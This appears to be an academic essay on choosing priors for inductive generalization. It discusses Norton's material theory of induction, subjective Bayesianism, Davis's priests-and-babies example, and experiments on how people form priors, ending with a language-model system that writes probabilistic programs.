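Norton (2021), in *Author's responses*, illustrates this with Marie Curie's work on radium chloride. Curie examined a tiny sample and concluded that all radium chloride forms crystals like those of barium chloride. The sample was in Paris and Curie had prepared it herself, but nobody would conclude that all radium chloride is in Paris or that she prepared all of it. All three inferences fit the rule "some F's are G, therefore all F's are G", but only the first is good, because mineralogists had learned that a substance's chemical composition largely determines its crystal form.

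The same approach explains why the sex of a few priests can reveal a great deal about the sex of the rest, while one baby's sex reveals almost nothing about another's. A religion that restricts an office to one sex usually does so by a rule that covers every holder of the office, whereas a baby's sex depends on which sperm happens to fertilize the egg. Under this theory, facts like these determine whether an inference is warranted, and no prior over every possible population is required.

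The philosopher Alan Baker suggested keeping general rules as defaults that we follow until we find a reason not to. Norton replies that a default has to be right most of the time, and that rules such as "all observed F's have been G, so the next one will be too" fail for most choices of F and G. The familiar examples succeed only because someone has picked the properties carefully. Goodman made the same point with grue, and the photographs of babies illustrate it well.

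He criticizes Laplace's rule of succession on similar grounds. The rule treats sunrises as independent events with an unknown chance. But the sun rises each day because the earth keeps turning, and a disaster that stopped one sunrise would probably stop the following ones too. The rule fits a coin drawn at random from an urn containing coins of every possible bias in equal numbers, but few real problems are like that.

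He also considers the chance that a person will wake up tomorrow. Here we can compare Laplace's rule with the figures he takes from American mortality tables:

| Person | Chance of not waking up, by Laplace's rule | Chance of not waking up, from mortality tables |
|---|---|---|
| Man aged 20 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 310,000 |
| Woman aged 100 | 1 in 36,500 | 1 in 1,000 |

The rule gives the hundred-year-old a higher probability of waking up tomorrow than a younger person, because she has woken up more often. Someone who knows how aging works would never use it to predict survival. Considering every possible prior for the unknown chance, instead of a flat one, doesn't solve the problem, because the probability of the next sunrise could then be anything from 0 to 1, no matter how many sunrises we had seen.

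### The Bayesian reply to Norton

A Bayesian can accept all these examples and include the facts in the calculation. Norton's own book, *The Material Theory of Induction*, describes Bayesian reasoning this way, with every probability conditional on background information B, as in Jaynes's notation. If B includes the mortality tables, the Bayesian doesn't have to use Laplace's rule. If B includes how sperm determine sex, Model B follows almost immediately for the babies. The Bayesian can also combine several facts and say how strongly they support a conclusion, whereas Norton's theory often lets us say only that the support is strong or weak.

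This reply works well when the facts are about frequencies, as in a mortality table, or when they settle the question. If B states that the Catholic Church ordains only men, the probability that all its priests are male is 1 before anyone looks at a photograph. Davis's imagined case is difficult because the viewer knows only that some religious offices exclude one sex. The viewer can write this into B, but it doesn't determine P(Φ | B). Norton complains in his preface that the necessary numbers must be "specified by considerations outside the calculation itself", and he is right about this viewer. Another chapter, *No Place to Stand*, extends his criticism from probability to every other calculus of inductive inference.

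But Norton's own theory doesn't help this viewer much either. He holds that a fact can warrant a scientist's inference by analogy even if the scientist doesn't know the fact. In the case of the photographs, a church rule that the viewer has never heard of would make it reasonable to generalize about priests. This may be a good account of why some inferences succeed, but a person can't use an unknown fact to decide what to believe. If the person must know the fact, we can ask how they learned it. Norton answers that they learned it through other inductions, which relied on other facts. His critics see this as another version of the regress.

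*The Facts of the Matter*, an early reply to Norton, objects that the main disputes between theories of induction are about standards and aims, which facts about a domain can't settle. In the case of the priests, two people might agree on everything known about religious offices and still reasonably disagree about whether three photographs are enough, because one wants to avoid believing a false generalization and the other wants to discover true ones quickly.

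### Personal judgment

On the subjective view, which Sterkenburg traces to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, a rational viewer may start from any prior, provided that their probabilities are consistent and they revise them by conditioning. The viewer supplies opinions about priests and babies, then uses the rules of probability to work out what those opinions imply about the photographs. Williamson's objective Bayesianism also requires maximum entropy.

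One objection to the subjective view is that it offers no guidance on which prior model to choose. A viewer who uses Model A for the babies and Model B for the priests has followed every rule, so the view gives no grounds for criticizing this person, whom Davis considered more irrational than Kahneman and Tversky's subjects.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts a consequence of this kind. His *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively* (2022) responds to Wayne Myrvold's worry about Pettigrew's earlier theory, which required people to adopt a uniform prior. Such a prior can prevent them from learning from experience. The newer theory no longer requires such priors but still permits them, "however little we like the consequences". So a person may be perfectly rational whether or not they ever generalize from the photographs of priests.

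Someone who thinks every sequence is equally probable can't expect any method of prediction to beat guessing, as the "no free lunch" theorem implies. By their own probabilities, they lose nothing by refusing to learn, so it is hard to show them that they are making a mistake.

Barnett and Li, in *Fool Me Once*, illustrate this with a cautious method that looks as if it ought to do better. Each prediction scores +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and declining to guess scores 0. Applied to the priests, the method predicts a man each time until a woman appears, and then stops predicting. It can never make more than one mistake, but it can be right many times. With three photographs, the results are:

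| Photographs | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman first | 1/2 | −1 |
| Man, then woman | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two men, then woman | 1/8 | +1 |
| Three men | 1/8 | +3 |

The small loss in half of the cases exactly cancels the larger gains in the others, so someone who starts with Model B has no reason to expect generalizing to help. They would expect an advantage only if they already gave more probability to sequences with a pattern.

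The best reply to the charge of abandoning guidance is that the other accounts also depend on judgment, but less visibly. Someone has to decide which earlier populations resemble the priests, which machine to use, or how strongly a fact supports a generalization. Sterkenburg argues that a Bayesian analysis helps by locating these assumptions in the prior. Other people can then ask where the assumptions are appropriate. This helps a scientist defending a model to colleagues more than it helps a viewer who has no idea which model to choose.

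The subjective view still gives grounds for criticizing many people who use Model B for the priests. Most of them probably believe that the existence of other all-male and all-female occupations makes an all-male priesthood more plausible. If so, Model B does not represent their opinions, and consistency requires them to use a different model. But this argument does not apply to someone who sincerely believes that no population is evidence about any other and that no priest is evidence about the next. On Pettigrew's view, even that person is within their rights.

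## Experiments on how people match priors to situations

Davis devised the priests and babies example to answer researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence who cite Cox's theorem and similar results as proof that a rational mind or machine must reason with probabilities. Davis quotes the psychologists Robert Jacobs and John Kruschke, who wrote in 2011 that probability theory "provides an optimal calculus" for uncertain knowledge. The theorem doesn't determine which prior model to use, but people might still be good at choosing one. Psychologists can test this, and thirty years earlier they had run an experiment much like Davis's.

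### One metal, one tribe and one bird

Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983), in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, took up a question John Stuart Mill asked in 1843: "Why is a single instance, in some cases, sufficient for a complete induction", when in other cases many instances do little to establish a general law? They suspected the answer lies in what people already believe about how much things of a given kind vary.

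In one experiment, 46 students at the University of Michigan, most of whom had never taken a statistics course, imagined exploring a little-known Pacific island and coming across a rare element called floridium, a bird called the shreeble and a tribe called the Barratos. All three were invented, so nobody could answer from memory. Each questionnaire described 1, 3 or 20 examples, all with the same property. The students estimated what percentage of all such things on the island had that property and explained their estimates.

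| Property | Average estimate | Students who cited uniformity | Students who cited variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium burns with a green flame | 94% | 31 | 6 |
| Floridium conducts electricity | 94% | 31 | 8 |
| Barratos men are brown | 94% | 31 | 8 |
| Shreebles nest in eucalyptus trees | 84% | 8 | 19 |
| Shreebles are blue | 81% | 6 | 22 |
| Barratos men are obese | 58% | 5 | 31 |

The averages combine all three sample sizes. Most of the students missing from each row said only that the examples they had seen were like that.

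After a single piece of floridium or a single brown tribesman, the most common estimate was 100%. The estimates for the birds, called shreebles, and for obesity were less extreme even after twenty examples. Sample size clearly affected only the estimates for obesity, with a weaker sign of an effect for the color of the birds. The lack of a clear effect for floridium is reasonable, because if every piece of an element behaves alike, one piece is as informative as twenty. Of the ten students who complained that a sample was too small, nine were complaining about the birds or about obesity.

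So people generalize freely from some samples and cautiously from others of exactly the same form, and their reasons refer to the kind of thing involved. But the students estimated a percentage, whereas Davis's experimenter asks for the probability of a law without exceptions. The two are hard to compare without knowing how people turn their beliefs into a single number. Suppose a student had Model A in mind for floridium, with a lump of probability p at "all" and another at "none". For the student to estimate 100% after one piece, p must be at least 1/4 if the student reports the median of the resulting distribution. If the student reports the mean, p must be 1/2, which gives zero probability to an element that only sometimes burns green.

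The obese tribesmen are not a close match for the babies either. Under a model like Model B, seeing twenty obese men would tell the students no more about the next man than seeing one would, yet they did learn more from larger samples. That seems right for an unfamiliar tribe, whose rate of obesity could be almost anything. A thought experiment by Nisbett and colleagues is closer to the babies. It sounds sensible to call nine grandsons and no granddaughters puzzling, but odd to say the same of three grandsons and no granddaughters, because three boys in a row could easily be chance. If births are independent and boys and girls are equally likely, the probability of all boys is 1 in 512 for nine grandchildren and 1 in 8 for three.

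People can have the right model and still not work out its consequences. In a 1972 study that Nisbett and colleagues describe, Kahneman and Tversky asked participants about two hospitals, one with 15 births a day and the other with 45. Most participants thought that days with at least 60% boys would be equally common at both. If each birth is an independent coin toss, this happens on about 30% of days at the small hospital and 12% at the large one. The participants surely believed that a baby's sex is a matter of chance, but they didn't apply that belief to the question.

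### Predicting lifespans, films and reigns

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006), in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*, mostly chose quantities whose real distributions they could look up. They gave 350 undergraduates, in two groups, five short questions each. The questions included how long an 18-year-old man will live and how long a poem is if a friend's favorite line is line 5. Others asked how much a film that has taken $10 million so far will take in total, or how long a US House member who has served for 15 years will serve in total. For each quantity, a student saw one of five possible starting numbers.

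Let t be the number the student sees and T the total to be predicted. Griffiths and Tenenbaum assumed that we are equally likely to come across the man at any point in his life, so the likelihood of t is 1/T if T is at least t, and zero otherwise. They based the prior on public records, including life tables, the takings of 5,302 films and the lengths of 1,000 poems. They then multiplied the prior by the likelihood to get a distribution for T, and took its median as the best prediction.

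The shape of the prior determines the form of the prediction rule. Lifespans roughly follow a bell curve with an average of 75 years and a standard deviation of 16. The best guess of a man's lifespan is therefore about 75 if he is 18, 39 or 51, and a little more than his present age if he is already old.

Film takings have a very different distribution, with many small films and a few enormous successes. The prior is roughly proportional to T^−γ for some positive number γ, a form known as a *power law*. Multiplying by 1/T and adding up the tail gives a probability of (t/T*)^γ that the total exceeds T*. Setting this to 1/2 yields

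T* = 2^(1/γ) × t

so the best guess is always the same multiple of the current figure. For films the multiple is about 1.5, which means that a film with $40 million so far should end up with about $60 million. Applied to people, this rule would have a girl of 10 die at 15 and her grandfather of 75 live to 112.

Terms in the House follow a third shape, the *Erlang distribution*, which is proportional to T × e^(−T/β). Multiplying it by the likelihood 1/T cancels the factor T and leaves an exponential decline, which has the same shape from any starting point. The best guess is therefore t + β ln 2, which adds the same number of years however long the member has served.

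The students' median answers followed all three patterns. Griffiths and Tenenbaum call the answers for lifespans, film running times, film takings, poem lengths and House terms "indistinguishable" from the Bayesian predictions. Answers for cake baking times were also close to the predictions, even though those times follow an irregular distribution with no simple formula. A single prior for every quantity fit the answers badly. With the 1/T form, which Jaynes derived for quantities of unknown scale, the best guess is always twice the current number, so the predicted lifespan of a man of 83 is 166 years.

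For the reigns of pharaohs, the students' answers had the right pattern but were too high. The historical records imply adding about 6.5 years to the length of a reign so far. Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students how long a pharaoh typically ruled, and the median reply was 30 years. A prior with that median implies adding about 12.4 years, which matched the original answers well. Griffiths and Tenenbaum suggest that the students were thinking of modern monarchs and didn't allow enough for the shorter lives of ancient Egyptians. If so, they based the shape of their prior on a familiar class, much as Kemp and colleagues' model uses earlier bags of marbles to interpret a new one.

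Two other questions provided no real test. When asked how long a couple's marriage would last, 52% of the students answered "forever", so Griffiths and Tenenbaum could not calculate a useful median and dropped the question. Nobody knew the true distribution of time spent on hold with a telephone box office, so the researchers tried all three shapes and kept the one that best fit the answers, a power law with γ = 2.43. Under this prior, someone who has waited three minutes should expect to wait four in total.

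Even the good fits are limited evidence about individuals, because each student answered only one question about each quantity and the curves come from the medians of many people. A crowd's median could follow the true distribution of film takings even if each member knew about only a few films. Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) raise this issue in the subtitle of their paper, *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition: The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*

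### The dispute over how researchers choose models

Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus thought that results like these depended too much on the researchers' choices. *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?* (Marcus and Davis, 2013) uses the poems as an example. Griffiths and Tenenbaum's calculation assumes that a person's favorite line is equally likely to be anywhere in the poem. Marcus and Davis checked an online collection of favorite passages and found that most were the first or last line, with last lines about twice as common as first lines. Anyone who knows this and hears that line 5 is a friend's favorite should suspect that the poem ends there. A model that includes this fact makes very different predictions from the original.

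Marcus and Davis also objected to how the original graph displayed the answers. It showed the total length of the poem, but a poem with a 67th line obviously has at least 67 lines. When they plotted only the lines still to come, the model retained some predictive value, but its predictions looked visibly different from the students' answers.

The film question has a similar problem, because films earn most of their money early. *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in its first three days and $533 million overall, so nobody heard a running total as low as $10 million. Most films now playing have already earned most of what they ever will. The best guess for a film's final total is therefore well below 1.5 times the current figure, so the students' guesses were too high.

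Strictly, these problems concern the likelihood, though Marcus and Davis present them as problems with the choice of prior. Records of poem lengths don't show how a friend picks a favorite line. The students may have known how long poems are and made a naive assumption about favorite lines, or they may have been wrong about both in ways that happened to cancel out. As Marcus and Davis point out, only independent evidence about the students' beliefs could separate these explanations. Griffiths and Tenenbaum collected such evidence for the pharaohs.

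Marcus and Davis add that researchers tend to report the tasks on which people do well. In one study, participants judged whether a tower of blocks would fall, and their answers fit a model that combined Newton's laws with small errors of perception. When Marcus and Davis applied the same model to a balance beam, which involves the same physics, it predicted that people would always answer correctly. But children and many adults often make mistakes, such as counting the weights on each side and ignoring their distance from the center.

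Goodman, Frank and colleagues, including Griffiths and Tenenbaum, replied to these criticisms in *Relevant and Robust* (2015). Their opponents thought their best point was about a model of communication. In the experiment behind it, a speaker wants to pick out a blue circle from three objects. "Blue" fits two of the objects and "circle" fits only one. In the model, speakers choose each word with a probability proportional to how specific it is, so they say "circle" two thirds of the time. Marcus and Davis had called this rule arbitrary, because under standard decision theory the speaker would always choose the more specific word. But a model in which speakers always did so fit the data much worse.

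Goodman and colleagues answered that they had used the same kind of rule, *soft-max*, throughout their work on communication. Soft-max makes better options more probable without making the best one certain. Marcus and Davis, in *Still searching for principles*, concede this and credit their consistency. But they note that Bayesian models of other abilities use other rules, and that nobody has proposed a general principle for choosing among them. Two studies of people predicting a ball's path used different rules for nearly the same task, and one tuned four parameters to the data.

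Using one rule across many studies makes it harder to fit each result after the fact. However, soft-max covers only the step from a belief to an answer. Marcus and Davis's later example concerns where the belief comes from. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz modeled how infants generalize from a few squeaky toys by assuming that the infants consider four hypotheses. Marcus and Davis counted 43 hypotheses that seemed about equally plausible beforehand, and more than 7,500 equally well-motivated Bayesian models.

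Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, responds to similar criticisms from other authors by arguing that some Bayesian models are flexible but the framework itself need not be. In one study, participants took the role of police and judged where a body lay from the reports of several unreliable witnesses. The task specified the prior probabilities, so the researchers had nothing to adjust. At the other extreme is John Anderson's model of how people sort objects into categories. After n objects, the model puts the next one in a new category with probability

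(1 − c) / ((1 − c) + cn)

After ten objects, this is 0.09 if c is 0.5 and 0.47 if c is 0.1, so the choice of c greatly affects the predictions.

Hahn is right that Bayes' theorem doesn't force researchers to tune their models. But in the examples without adjustable numbers, either the task supplies the probabilities or the participants state them. Such studies can show that people combine probabilities well, but not how someone with only general knowledge about religious offices arrives at a prior for the priests.

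### Working backwards from the answers

Davis built Models A and B to fit the answers a sensible person would give. Since theorists derive the models from the answers in this way, Davis tentatively suggests that only the answers may be psychologically real and that the models may be "theoretical fictions". If so, a person looking at the photographs has no prior distribution over the fraction of male priests that an experiment could uncover.

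Davis also doubts that people have a stable prior probability for most statements. Participants will give a number when asked, but would give a different one if asked differently. Another of Nisbett and colleagues' experiments supports this doubt. Michigan students watched a video of a male student making a choice, such as whether to listen to rock or classical music, and then estimated how many of 100 participants had chosen the same. Half of the Michigan students had first listed the most common majors, ethnic backgrounds and religions at his university, and they generalized more from the single person they saw. Making the list taught them nothing new about him or his university, but it apparently reminded them how much its students have in common.

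A defender of Bayesian psychology can answer that we understand anyone by working backwards. Oaksford (2014), in *Normativity, interpretation, and Bayesian models*, relies on the philosopher Donald Davidson's *principle of charity*. To work out what other people believe, we have to assume that they reason roughly as we do and look for beliefs that would make sense of what they say and do. In Oaksford's view, a psychologist does the same when picking the theory that makes the most rational sense of the data.

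This is a good description of how we interpret one another, but it makes a successful fit less impressive. Davis constructed a consistent prior even for the subject whose confidence in Φ jumped from 0.1 to 0.9 and back. A fitted prior becomes informative when it also predicts something new. The prior for pharaohs did this, because one group of students supplied the typical reign and another made the predictions, but the prior for time on hold came from the same answers it was meant to explain.

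Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, recommend remaining agnostic about whether Bayesian models describe anything in the mind. They argue that researchers seldom compare these models with other ways of representing uncertainty, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, and that Bayesian models are no simpler or more rational than the alternatives. They suggest that scientists may prefer them partly because statistics and machine learning offer so many ready-made tools. Nisbett and colleagues' findings fit this view, since the students' reasons show that they thought about how much elements and tribes vary, but not that they represented that variation as a probability distribution.

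### Programs that write the model

In 2013 Davis knew of little work in psychology, philosophy or artificial intelligence on how people use their knowledge of the world to choose a model. In *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025) propose that people build a small, temporary model for each new situation from whatever knowledge seems relevant. They tested the idea by having a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, build these models.

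Their system starts from a short description of a sporting event, some results and some questions, and works in stages:

- The language model translates the results and questions into code, with placeholders for quantities that the system has yet to define.
- It writes out relevant background knowledge in ordinary English, for example that rowing speed varies widely among athletes and that stronger athletes tend to row faster.
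- It lists the quantities involved and which of them depend on which others.
- It turns all of this into a *probabilistic program*, which is code that specifies a prior model by making random choices.

The language model produces and scores several candidates along the way, and the system passes the best ones to the next stage. Once the program is complete, a standard algorithm conditions it on the results and calculates the answers.

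Wong and colleagues compared these answers with people's judgments in three experiments. The first used detailed descriptions of tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Participants judged qualities such as an athlete's strength and predicted who would win the next contest. The second experiment named the relevant quantities but left out how they affect one another, which participants had to fill in from their own knowledge. For the third, they asked other people for new information that would change their predictions and added it to the descriptions, which therefore included considerations that no researcher could have built into a model in advance.

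In all three experiments, the system matched people's judgments better than the language model alone, whether the language model answered immediately or reasoned step by step first. The full system also matched them better than versions with parts removed. This is evidence that the two stages work well together, with the language model finding what is relevant and the program keeping the probabilities consistent. But Wong and colleagues measured agreement with people, so the results don't show that the models were right about sport.

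The knowledge specific to each situation came from the description and the language model's training. The researchers also included worked examples from other tasks in their instructions. Wong and colleagues treat choosing a program as a search for the most useful candidate, and conditioning is used only after the program exists.

To try this system on Davis's problem, we would have to invent a religious office, as Nisbett and colleagues invented floridium, because a language model has almost certainly learned that Catholic priests are men. The language model might then write that some offices are open to only one sex and give this a probability. If it wrote 0.2, split equally between the sexes, the program would be Model A with p = 0.1. If it wrote two thirds, the program would have Jeffreys's prior, which generalizes much faster. The conditioning algorithm would run equally well on either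 program.
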